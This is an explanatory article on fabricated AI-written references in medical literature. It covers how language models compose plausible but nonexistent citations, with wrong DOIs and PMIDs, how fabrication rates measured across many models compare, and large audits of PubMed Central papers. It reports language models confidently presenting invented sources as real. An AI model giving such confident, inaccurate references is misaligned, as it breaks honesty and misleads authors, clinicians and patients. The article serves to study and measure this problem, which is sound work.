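# Fabricated AI references in the medical literature

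## What a fabricated reference is and how medical literature is searched

A fabricated reference is an entry in a bibliography whose title matches no existing publication. Journalists and researchers also call these hallucinated, phantom or ghost citations. Language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from large bodies of text to predict what comes next. When a user asks one for sources, it sometimes writes references to studies that nobody carried out. Authors have let some of these into published medical papers, where they look much like the real references around them.

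*The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* feature by Naddaf and Quill (2026), examines a fabricated reference in detail. The reference attributes "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions" to Schleider, Abel and Weisz, and places it in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* for 2022, volume 18, pages 351 to 378. No such article exists. An AI model wrote the reference during a 2025 study, probably the one that Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) report in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, for six short literature reviews on three mental disorders. Half of the reviews were about digital treatments.

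Nearly every part of the reference matches something real. Jessica Schleider is a psychologist at Northwestern University who studies single-session mental health treatments. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (Schleider, 2026) lists two papers by the same three authors in the same order, from 2015 and 2019, and the 2019 paper reports on a trial of a single-session treatment. A 2020 article she wrote with other co-authors has "future directions" in its title. The CV lists no such article for 2022.

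The journal is real too, and its volume 18 did come out in 2022. But the contents list of Annual Reviews' *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* (2022) shows other articles on the pages the reference gives. A review of recurrent depression fills pages 329 to 357 and one on suicide among African American adolescents fills 359 to 385, so the invented article would start near the end of the first and stop partway through the second. The reference's DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers attach to an article, begins with the same characters as the journal's real DOIs but leads to nothing.

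*Single-Session Interventions for Mental Health Problems and Service Engagement* (Schleider, Zapata and colleagues, 2025) is a real review of the same subject, published in the same journal. Its title begins with the same five words as the invented one, so a hurried reader who searched for those words could easily mistake the real review for the one in the bibliography.

### Four faults that are easy to confuse

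Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) point out in *Fabricated citations*, a *Lancet* audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, that an author who lists a reference vouches that the source exists and that it supports the claim. In a fabricated reference, the source does not exist.

A reference error is a mistake in the cited details of a real source, such as a wrong year, author or identifier. Topaz and colleagues give the example of a reference listed as "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID". Somebody had probably shortened the real article's title, which is about people with intellectual disabilities in the transition to adulthood.

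An unsupported citation refers to a real source, and its details may all be correct, but the source does not support the claim. Specialists call this a quotation error. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) describe an old case in which authors stated that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned the condition.

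A fabricated paper can be found and read, but its research is invented. An example would be a journal article with a working DOI that reports a drug trial that enrolled no patients. Many fabricated papers come from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts or places on their author lists. A fabricated paper can also contain fabricated references. According to *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), from the University of Minnesota news service CIDRAP, the Lancet team found 11 papers from 2025 in one surgical journal that shared two core authors and had 15 fabricated references between them. The team considers this pattern consistent with a paper mill.

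Researchers differ on what separates a fabricated reference from a real one cited with errors. Linardon and colleagues counted a reference as genuine if they could find a real publication that closely matched both its title and its authors, regardless of errors in the volume, pages or DOI. Topaz and colleagues ran an automated search and counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of four databases.

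Naddaf and Quill describe a reference that could be classified as either fabricated or garbled. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, learned that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a manuscript he had posted online in 2021, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, where he had never published it, and the DOI did not lead to his work. Cabanac suspected an AI hallucination. A checker who accepts close matches could instead record it as a badly garbled reference to a real document, so two careful counts of the same papers can disagree.

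### Where the papers and their records are

Medical searches usually start with PubMed, a free index run by the US National Library of Medicine. It has about 37 million records. According to the library's *MEDLINE/PubMed Citations*, PubMed contains bibliographic details and abstracts but not full articles, though many records link to the full text elsewhere. Each record has a number, the PMID, which never changes and is never reused for another article, according to the Claremont Colleges Library.

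PubMed Central (PMC) is an archive of full articles, separate from PubMed. It began with two journals in 2000 and held 11.3 million articles in fiscal year 2025, according to the National Library of Medicine's *About PMC*. PMC stores its articles in XML, a format that labels each part of a document, and the library allows bulk downloads of some collections, so a program can extract the reference lists from millions of papers. Most audits of fabricated references therefore use PMC's open-access articles, so their results describe those articles better than they describe the medical literature as a whole.

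Publishers and preprint servers register DOIs with one of nine agencies, of which Crossref is the dominant one in scholarly publishing. Crossref's *On metadata enrichment* reports 24,000 member organisations and 180 million records. The agencies' systems are not connected, so a genuine DOI registered with another agency can be missing from Crossref. OpenAlex is an open catalogue of more than 250 million scholarly works from all fields.

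Google Scholar covers journals, preprints, conference papers, theses and grey literature, meaning reports and other documents from outside regular publishing. *Types of Errors Hiding in Google Scholar Data* (2022) reports mistakes in 57 of 274 titles extracted from it. Some titles were incomplete, and some gave a chapter title instead of the book's title. An author who copies a reference from Google Scholar can therefore introduce an error even without using a language model.

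A working identifier is little evidence that a reference is real unless it leads to an article with the cited title. In *Assessment of the capacity of ChatGPT as a self-learning tool* (2023), researchers asked ChatGPT for sources on pharmacology questions. One of the sources it gave was a review of proton pump inhibitors, a class of drugs that reduce stomach acid, but the link led to a real PMC page holding a 1959 journal item about preventive medicine in the Second World War. Linardon and colleagues found 33 fabricated references to which GPT-4o had attached a DOI, and 21 of those DOIs worked but led to unrelated articles. These references are harder to catch than ones with a dead DOI, such as the Schleider reference.

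Checking a single doubtful reference can take many searches. The researchers looked it up in Google Scholar, then searched for the full list of authors, then for the full title. If nothing turned up, they repeated the search in Google, PubMed, Scopus (a commercial index) and WorldCat (a library catalogue). Finally, they looked through the journal's volume and issue and used the publisher's search page. They called the reference fabricated only if all of these searches failed.

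### Why a reference matters in medicine

A reference lets readers check a claim instead of relying on the author's word. If a doctor reads that a drug halves relapses in some illness, she can look up the cited study in PubMed by its title or PMID. She can then read the abstract, and the full text if it is free, to see whether the patients resembled hers, what dose they took and how large the effect was.

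She will often start further from the original research. Researchers may first post a study as a preprint, a manuscript that anyone can read before other scientists have reviewed it. A journal then sends it to peer reviewers and publishes it if they and the editors approve. Other researchers collect the published studies in a systematic review, which follows a fixed plan for finding and judging all the research on one question. Baethge and Jergas, for instance, registered their plan in advance, screened 5,094 database records, read 52 reports in full, and combined the results with those of their earlier review. A professional society or health agency may then use such reviews to write a clinical guideline, a set of recommendations on whom to treat and how. Guidelines rely on the references in reviews, and reviews rely on the references in studies, but a busy doctor may read only the guideline.

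References also serve different purposes within a paper, as Cohen and Yagel (2026) describe in *Did you cite your sources?* References in the introduction justify doing the study, those in the methods support the choice of questionnaires, definitions and statistics, and those in the discussion place the result among earlier findings. References matter most in a review, because the cited studies are its data. A fabricated reference to a background fact may do little damage to a trial's own results, but a fabricated study in a review adds an invented finding to the data.

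Unsupported citations already do this kind of harm. *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature* (2024) examines citations to a 2020 paper on folic acid, a vitamin that countries add to flour to prevent birth defects of the brain and spine. About 70% of the citations were inaccurate, and 21 of the citing papers misstated or even reversed the paper's findings. A reader who doubts one of these citations can check the 2020 paper, but a reader who looks up a fabricated reference finds no paper and has to decide whether the study is missing, badly cited or made up.

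Maxim Topaz, who led the Lancet audit, told CBS News that doctors could be basing treatment decisions on studies that never existed. His audit counted references in papers but did not check whether any of them had affected a patient's treatment.

When a published paper has an error, the journal has three main remedies. One is a correction, which fixes the error and lets the paper stand. The *International Dental Journal* issued one in March 2026, two months after Cabanac used PubPeer, a site where readers comment on published papers, to report the faulty reference to his work. One of the dental paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that the reference was suggested by a language model and did not affect the conclusions.

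An expression of concern is a notice, usually from an editor, that a paper's integrity is in doubt. A retraction is a notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper, which normally stays online, marked as retracted. Under National Library of Medicine policy, PubMed labels the record of a retracted article and links it to the retraction notice, so a reader who looks up the PMID will see the label. A fabricated reference has no article to retract or label, so a journal can act only on the paper that cites it.

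### How many references were wrong before language models

Medical bibliographies were unreliable long before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) quotes Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, who warned that cited sources may be misquoted, unreliable and "occasionally even imaginary".

Topaz and colleagues put the old error level at about one reference in four, a figure that other writers repeat. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 studies and found a similar total error rate of 25.4%. But that rate counts only quotation errors, where the cited source does not properly support the claim, and excludes misspelt names and wrong page numbers.

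The same two researchers have since lowered their estimate of the error rate to 16.9%. Their 2025 analysis covers 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations from 1984 to 2022, almost all of them older than ChatGPT. About half of the errors were major, meaning that the source did not support the claim at all. Rates varied widely between studies, and the analysis suggests that a new study could find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

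The drop from 25.4% reflects a change in how the rate was calculated and is not evidence that authors became more careful. Authors often cite one source at several points in a paper, but some of the older surveys had reported only how many references they checked. For those surveys, Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations at roughly one and a half per reference, which made the denominator larger and the rate smaller. Applying the same adjustment to the original 28 studies gave 17.0%. Baethge and Jergas found no trend over time.

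Errors in the details of a reference were even more common. *Technical editing of articles before they are published in medical journals* (Wager and Middleton, 2021), a Cochrane review with searches up to 2007, covered 66 surveys of reference accuracy. In the median survey, 38% of references contained such errors. *Accuracy of the references in JIAPS* (Mohta, 2008) checked a single issue of an Indian journal of children's surgery and found errors in 29 of 106 references, mostly in authors' names.

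One in four is a fair round number for the error rate before language models only if "error" stays vague. A better baseline is over a third for wrong details and about a sixth for unsupported citations. Linardon and colleagues found mistakes in 45% of the GPT-4o references that led to a real publication, not far above the 38% for references that people had put together. The comparison is loose, because the GPT-4o count included wrong DOIs, the most frequent fault, and many of the older surveys looked at papers from before DOIs were common. Still, a wrong page number or a misspelt name is poor evidence that a machine wrote the reference.

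These surveys provide much less information about references to works that do not exist. Of the 114 references in his issue, Mohta could not verify eight, mostly to textbooks, and left them out of the count. That was reasonable in 2008, when a source that could not be found was most likely just hard to obtain.

A language model generates a fabricated reference, and an author copies it into a manuscript without looking it up. The reference can then pass a preprint server's screening or a journal's peer review and reach the indexes, where search engines, AI tools and the writers of reviews, guidelines and patient leaflets may pick it up. Papers that contain it can also become part of a training corpus, the text from which a later model learns.

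## How language models produce references that do not exist

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how probable every token in its vocabulary is as the next one, given the text so far. It adds one of the likelier tokens and repeats the process with the longer text. A model without a search tool writes references the same way. It cannot look up papers in PubMed, and no step checks the finished reference against a list of real papers. It can draw only on what it retained from training, which may be the whole reference, word for word, for a famous paper but is very little for most papers.

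### Composing a reference piece by piece

The parts of the invented Schleider reference suggest how a model may have produced it, though nobody can replay the computation. In a text about brief psychological treatments, "Schleider" is a likely surname to open a reference. The names "Abel" and "Weisz" are then likely to follow, because the three appear together on real papers. A title ending in "current status and future directions" reads like a review article, which makes an *Annual Review* journal likely. Volume 18 matches the year 2022, and the page numbers only have to be plausible.

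The probability a language model gives a reference is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each given the pieces before it. Whether anyone published the paper is not part of the calculation. For a paper that appears thousands of times in the training text, the most likely piece at each step is usually the true one. For an obscure paper, the probability is spread over many candidates, and the model still has to output one of them. The resulting reference tends to look right to a specialist. *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry* summarises an early ChatGPT test by Gravel and colleagues in which 95% of the fabricated references named authors who had published relevant work.

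Language models get some parts of a reference wrong more often than others. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine open models write 108,000 references on computer science topics and checked each field against OpenAlex. When the prompt asked for 15 references, the models got 11% to 40% of titles right but only 3% to 13% of author lists. Citation style made no measurable difference.

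Medical references show the same weakness. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 model-written references that led to a real paper with a working identifier. The journal was right in 97.1% of them, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. In the wrong lists, the first author was typically correct and the co-authors were invented. A plausible reason is that papers often shorten a long author list to the first few names and "et al.", so the later names appear less often in training text.

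Chen and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell correct fields from wrong ones in one of their models, Qwen2.5-32B. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the field they were trained on. On other fields, such as titles for a probe trained on author lists, they scored between 0.46 and 0.59, which is close to chance. This fits the idea that references go wrong one field at a time. It also means that the model's internal activity contains traces of the error, even though nothing in the printed reference marks one field as less certain than another.

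### Why an invented reference can have a working DOI

In the study by Linardon and colleagues, most of the DOIs on GPT-4o's fabricated references led to real but unrelated articles. The researchers did not investigate why, but the way publishers number articles is a likely explanation. Many DOIs consist of a fixed part for the publisher or journal, followed by a running number. A model that reproduces the fixed part but gets the number wrong can easily produce another article's DOI. Where a publisher uses long irregular codes, a wrong digit is more likely to produce a DOI that does not exist.

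An invented PMID is even more likely to match a real article. A PMID is a plain number of up to eight digits, and PubMed is so large that most numbers in the range belong to some article. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) found some PMIDs that were off by a single digit and others that belonged to a different article in the same journal or volume. In the 26-model test, Topaz and colleagues found the exact title of a real cardiovascular study paired with the PMID of an orthodontics paper.

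### Why the model does not leave the reference out

Training discourages language models from answering "I don't know" when they have no suitable source to give. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) points to two causes. Learning to predict the next token favours fluent, plausible text over accurate text. Later training on human ratings can make this worse if raters score "I don't know" below a confident answer.

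Whether a model writes references also depends on the request. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models questions about four research fields, once with a request for references and once without. Across 3,030 answers to the questions without that request, no model wrote a formal reference. Authors who get fabricated references from a model without search have therefore usually asked for references, or for a kind of text that needs them.

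Because the choice of tokens involves chance, fabricated references also change from one attempt to the next. Naser ran each prompt three times. His checks matched 28.6% of the references that appeared in only one run to a real paper, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared in two or more. Topaz and colleagues included fifty test passages from published papers that had cited a fabricated reference at that point in the text. The models rarely reproduced that reference, and when they fabricated one, it was generally new.

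### Why rarely cited subjects fare worse

If a model most reliably reproduces what appeared most often in its training data, it should fabricate more references on obscure subjects. Linardon and colleagues designed their GPT-4o study to test this within a single field. For each of the three mental disorders, they requested a general overview and a narrower review of digital treatments, each with at least 20 references. Of the 176 references in the six reviews, 35 (19.9%) were fabricated. The rate was 6% for major depression, which has a very large literature, compared with 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder.

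Narrowing the subject had a less consistent effect. For binge eating, 11 of 24 references in the digital review were fabricated, against 6 of 36 in the overview. For body dysmorphic disorder, the digital review had the lower rate, with 4 of 17 fabricated against 10 of 31 in the overview. Linardon and colleagues collected only one answer per prompt, so a single list with many fabricated references can change these figures a lot. The difference between depression and the other two disorders is more reliable.

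Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger sample. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, they gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 real papers from eight fields, including medicine, and asked who wrote them. They calculated the error rate by adding the invented names to the missing ones and dividing by the number of distinct names across the true and generated lists. If a paper has four authors and the model lists two of them plus one invented name, the error rate is three out of five, or 60%. Error rates exceeded 98% for rarely cited papers and fell below 37% for highly cited ones, with the same trend in every field and every model.

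Citation counts serve here as a proxy for how often a paper appears in training text, which the companies keep secret. Zhong and colleagues tested this proxy against two open training collections and found that papers with four citations or fewer hardly appeared in them. Such papers make up a large part of the literature. In the researchers' full set of 1.92 million papers, the median was seven citations, and 37% had two or fewer.

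*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 could reproduce the details of computer science papers almost verbatim once the papers had about 1,000 citations.

Zhong and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version of their test. They concluded that the models often did hold the information about obscure papers, and that most failures on these papers were failures to recall the names, much as people can fail to recall a name they would recognise.

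Models also do worse with new papers, because few other texts mention them yet and some appeared after the model's training ended. In Naser's test, all ten models did worse when asked for "recent and influential" references than for "seminal and foundational" ones, by an average of 19 percentage points. This is a problem for medical authors, who often use models to find recent work.

References are also less accurate in long lists. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy was highest for the first two references in an answer and dropped sharply after that. For one model, the share of correct titles fell from 57% when the prompt asked for five references to 33% when it asked for fifteen.

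### Tests of models writing from memory

Early fabrication rates are now mostly of historical interest because the models tested are long out of date. Walters and Wilder reported in 2023 that 55% of references from GPT-3.5 and 18% from GPT-4 were fabricated, and medical tests of ChatGPT from the same period found rates of 47% and 69%.

Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested newer models on neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and strokes. On March 10, 2026, they asked GPT-5.3, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, with web search switched off, for ten papers from 2020 or later on each of ten topics. The prompt told the models not to fabricate any. Two specialists, who did not know which model had produced each reference, checked all 300. GPT-5.3 fabricated 27% of its references, Grok-4 50% and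 DeepSeek-V3 8%.

Fabricated references tended to cluster in particular lists. Grok-4 fabricated none of its ten references on persistently high pressure inside the skull and nine of ten on multimodal brain monitoring. A hundred references per model therefore carry less information than a hundred independent ones would, and after Seifi and Seyfi allowed for this, the difference between Grok-4 and GPT-5.3 was no longer statistically significant. They also found that 54% of fabricated references had no DOI or PMID, compared with 26% of the others. A missing identifier is a mild warning sign, though DeepSeek-V3 included a DOI or PMID in all eight of its fabricated references.

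In the broadest medical test so far, Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it in full. The models were released between March 2023 and May 2026 and had no web search. Of the 24,518 responses the researchers classified, 55.4% were fabricated references and 14.9% were correct in every field. Among the five models that came out in 2026, the fabricated share was 35.3% and the fully correct share 31.8%.

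The overall figure includes some very small models, so the range across models is more informative. Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, fabricated references 98.4% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 named a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% of its responses, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 75.8%. Among models of different sizes from the same developer, the smallest always named real papers with working identifiers least often.

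Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but in 52.1% of its responses it gave no reference and stated that it could not supply reliable details. When it did give a reference, the reference was fabricated 21.3% of the time. Declining is better for an author than a fabricated reference, because the author then knows to search for a source. But the low overall rate does not show that Claude Opus 4.8 knows the literature unusually well.

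No published test appears to cover medical references written by models released in the second half of 2026. The closest evidence is *NitiBench+* (2026), which counts how often models cite nonexistent sections of Thai law when they answer from memory. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, did this once in 4,940 citations, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon once in 3,692. The rate was 0.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and 14.9% for GLM 5.3 Flash, a smaller Chinese model. This is probably an easier test than citing medical papers, because a country's laws are a much smaller body of text and a guessed section number in a long statute will often exist. Still, the results make it risky to apply the 35.3% figure to today's strongest models, which may also do much better on medical references.

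### What changes when the model can search

In a search-grounded answer, software first queries a search engine or database and adds the results to the model's input. The model still predicts one token at a time, but when the input contains a paper's title and authors, the most likely continuation is usually a copy of them.

Language models copy references very reliably from supplied records. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) reports an experiment in which eleven models had to choose their citations from records in the prompt. At most 1.2% of any model's citations matched none of those records, and the rate was zero for five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

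Results from commercial products are more mixed, because the products have to find the records first. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (Kang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them in April 2025. Hypospadias is a condition, treated with surgery, in which the opening of a boy's urethra is in the wrong place. The researchers asked each product ten common questions from parents and requested sources. OpenEvidence, a medical service that bases its answers on published literature, gave 47 references, all of which could be verified. DeepSeek gave 39, of which 13 (33%) were fabricated. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none, but 34 of its 40 were vague mentions of a guideline that a reader could not look up.

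This comparison supports the use of search but does not isolate its effect, since the products differ in many other ways. It also suggests that an answer should not be judged by its bibliography alone. Eight clinicians reviewed the advice itself and gave OpenEvidence five of the nine most severe safety flags, including one for recommending routine hormone treatment before surgery in mild cases.

Bernstein and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 as an ordinary paying user would use it, with search available but not forced. They turned 70 recommendations from four American orthopaedic guidelines into questions, and five medical students each asked it all 70. The 350 answers contained 2,736 references. Only 7.13% were fabricated, but 49.34% were correct in every detail, and 28 answers had reference lists with no errors. Titles sometimes blended two similar studies. The researchers did not record when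 ChatGPT-5 searched, so some of these errors may come from answers it wrote without searching.

In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and first authors of 931 real papers. With search enabled, the models were asked to write an entry for each paper in BibTeX, a format many scientists use to store references when they write papers. Because the papers exist, this measures reference errors more than fabrication. The models got 83.6% of the fields in the entries right, but only 50.9% of entries were entirely correct. Medicine was the hardest of the four disciplines.

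Even when the models could search, accuracy fell from 92.7% for popular papers to 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. The models searched for more than 97% of the recent papers, so failure to search cannot explain the drop. Either the search did not find a good record, or the model did not copy the details correctly. When software fetched the official record and the model used it to revise its entry, the share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%.

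Search tools can also produce web addresses that never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links in answers from ten systems. They counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. The share of invented links ranged from 3% to 13% across the systems. It averaged 10.7% for two "deep research" agents, which run many searches to write a long report, and 4.8% for simpler search tools. Google's agent accounted for the gap, with a rate of 13.3% compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's. An invented link can be attached to a real paper, so these rates are not directly comparable with those for fabricated references.

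Web search helps least when the user asks for more papers than the search can easily find. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5, with web search available, for references on pacemaker treatment for heart failure. None were fabricated when they requested ten at a time. When they then asked for 11 to 22 clinical studies per topic, to match the number in published systematic reviews, 17% were fabricated, nearly all of them on a topic where research was still emerging. A plausible explanation is that ChatGPT-5 produced the remaining references from memory once its search results ran out.

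None of these medical studies ran identical prompts with search on and off, so although the direction of the effect is clear enough, its size for medical references is still a guess.

### Why the measured rates differ so much

The medical tests give fabrication rates from zero to more than half. Much of that spread comes from the tests themselves.

| Test | Task | Search | What counted as fabricated | Fabricated |
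|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linardon and colleagues | Reviews of three mental disorders | Not stated | No real work with closely matching title and authors | 19.9% (GPT-4o) |
| Seifi and Seyfi | Ten recent papers on each topic | Off | No trace in PubMed, Crossref, Google Scholar or by DOI | 8% to 50% |
| Topaz and colleagues | The missing reference in a passage | Off | Title in none of four indexes | 55.4% (26 models) |
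| Bernstein and colleagues | Sources for orthopaedic advice | Available | No such study, or none in PubMed | 7.13% (ChatGPT-5) |
| Kang and colleagues | Sources for answers to parents | Varied by product | Article could not be found | 0% to 33% |
| Di Febo and colleagues | Lists of papers on heart failure | Available | No source found by DOI or title | 0%, or 17% for longer lists |

How often a model fabricates references probably depends heavily on the task. When a prompt asks for references on a broad topic, the model can produce the papers it knows best. Naser found that the real papers his models cited had median citation counts of 359 or more, in fields where the typical paper has 50 to 100. Topaz and colleagues' request left much less choice, because the reference had to fit one particular sentence. Most of their passages had also been published with a fabricated reference, and some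 of those may have made claims for which no obvious source exists. Their 55.4% is therefore best read as the result of a hard test.

The definition of a fabricated reference can change the measured rate just as much. Bernstein and colleagues counted a real study as fabricated if PubMed did not index it, which raises their figure. Linardon and colleagues used a more lenient matching rule, which lowers theirs. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) puts references that nobody can confirm or rule out in a separate category, "unresolved".

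The share of references counted as hallucinated in Naser's data depends heavily on the pass mark. His software compared 69,557 references with three databases and gave each a match score from 0 to 100. With a pass mark of 80, about 42% failed, and he reported them as hallucinated. With a pass mark of 65, only about 17% failed. The lower mark looks more accurate for the borderline cases, because when he had a search-equipped model check 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, it found that 71 were real. Only 6% of the references that failed at 80 bore no detectable resemblance to any indexed paper. Most of the others were distorted versions of real ones.

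## How many fabricated references reach published medical papers

Testing AI models can measure how often they invent references when asked for them, but not how many of those references reach published papers. In April and May 2026, three teams published estimates based on the papers themselves. Two of the teams studied the same archive, PMC, but their rates differ by a factor of about twenty.

### The Lancet audit

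Maxim Topaz started his audit after an embarrassment of his own. He had used an AI chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked the references, but the journal's editor queried one of them. The chatbot had added a study that did not exist, as he recounts in an interview by 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*

Topaz and colleagues took the open-access papers in PMC from 1 January 2023 to 18 February 2026. There were 2,471,758 of them, with 125,615,773 references. The check had five steps:

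1. The team kept only references that had a PMID in the article's XML file. This left 97.1 million, or 77%. Most of the others pointed to websites, books and grey literature.
2. Software fetched the record behind each PMID from PubMed and Crossref and compared it with the details in the citing paper. It flagged the reference if the two texts differed too much.
3. A pattern filter removed flags that came from errors in reading the file.
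4. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, screened the remaining cases and removed those that looked like formatting differences, such as an informally shortened title.
5. Software searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A title that appeared in none of them counted as a fabricated reference. A title that turned up under a different identifier counted as a reference error.

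The filters are strict because the audit is large. If the software wrongly flagged only one real reference in 10,000 as fabricated, it would produce about 9,700 false alarms. Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the project's hardest technical problem.

The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) misprints the total as 4,406. Of the affected papers, 2,564 had one or two fabricated references and 246 had three or more. The worst case that CIDRAP describes is a 2025 paper on urinary diversion surgery in a cancer journal. Of its 30 checked references, 18 were fabricated, all on the paper's narrow surgical topic and all attributed to real urologists.

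In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the share was one paper in 458. During the first seven weeks of 2026 it reached one in 277, about ten times the 2023 level. Most news coverage reported a twelvefold rise, which refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That number rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. It grew faster than the share of affected papers because those papers also contained more fabricated references, about 1.1 each in 2023 and 1.6 in early 2026.

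Three reviewers independently checked 500 entries in a masked test of the system. Its precision, the share of flagged references that are truly fabricated, was 91%. Agreement among the reviewers was 0.71, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so they sometimes disagreed about a reference even after checking it closely.

At 91% precision, about 360 of the 4,046 are probably real references that the system misjudged. These errors matter more for the trend than for the total. If they fell evenly across all papers, they would add about 1.5 per 10,000 papers every year, which is a trivial part of the 2026 rate but more than a third of the 2023 rate. The true rise would then be closer to twentyfold than twelvefold. If they made up 9% of each year's count, the rise would still be twelvefold.

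The test did not measure recall, the share of fabricated references that the system flags. Measuring it would require people to look up every reference in a sample of papers by hand. The count of 4,046 is therefore close to a confirmed minimum, and the audit did not measure how much higher the real number is.

Ella Flemyng, head of editorial policy and research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, called the findings "serious" but told Retraction Watch that the letter lacked considerable detail about its methods. She thinks confidence in the result depends on how the team designed and validated the AI system, how it handled errors, and whether others could reproduce the work.

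In ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026), Topaz said that the core of the method is a yes-or-no check against four databases and does not rest on AI judgment. The order of the steps mostly supports him. If Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly kept a real reference as suspect, the database search could still find its title and clear it, but no later step could recover a fabricated reference that the model had wrongly discarded. Errors by the AI screen should therefore lower the count. Topaz's answer does not address Flemyng's wish for more detail, and the database search can also make mistakes, for example when a real title is too garbled to match.

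Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, called the audit "simplistic" because it gives the same weight to a fabricated reference in an introduction as to one that serves as data, as in a review. He also thinks it is a bigger problem when AI describes real papers wrongly or chooses them with a bias, and that nobody can yet detect this.

Neither point challenges the count, and Topaz accepts much of the first. He told Retraction Watch that a paper deserves retraction if its conclusions depend on fabricated references, but that a correction may be enough for one or two incidental ones. Still, that objection limits what a doctor can conclude from the count. One in 277 papers had at least one fabricated reference, but nobody has sorted those papers by whether the reference mattered. The closest analysis in the audit compared types of paper and found a higher rate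 in review articles.

### Measuring the rise above the old error rate

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of references each year that their software could not match to a real publication, and how far that share rose after language models came into wide use. For example, if 1.00% of references in an archive had always gone unmatched because of odd formatting or obscure sources, and 1.27% now do, the method would attribute the extra 0.27 percentage points to language models. It does not determine which individual references are fabricated.

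They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives. Three of these host preprints: arXiv (mathematics, physics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). From the fourth, PMC, they drew a random 10% of papers from 2020 to 2025, or 374,807 papers with 19.2 million references. They did not include medRxiv, the main preprint server for clinical medicine.

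The team first searched for each title in an index built from OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, another large catalogue, and matched 95.1% of the references. They then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove entries that did not look like academic works, such as news articles, which brought the unmatched share down to 2.33%. Cleaning up badly extracted titles and searching again reduced it to 1.54%. Finally, they looked up the remaining references in Google Scholar and accepted those with a clear record or consistent signs that several papers had cited a work with the same title.

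The share of unmatched references was fairly stable through late 2022 and then rose in all four archives, most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.27% of references in PMC, 0.21% in bioRxiv, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PMC gained 8,140 hallucinated references that month, about twice as many as the Lancet audit found in three years, and that the other three archives together gained about 4,600.

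Their widely repeated total for 2025, 146,932, covers all four archives. The data end in August, so the total depends on the trend having continued to December. Most of the total comes from PMC, and they scaled that part up from the 10% sample.

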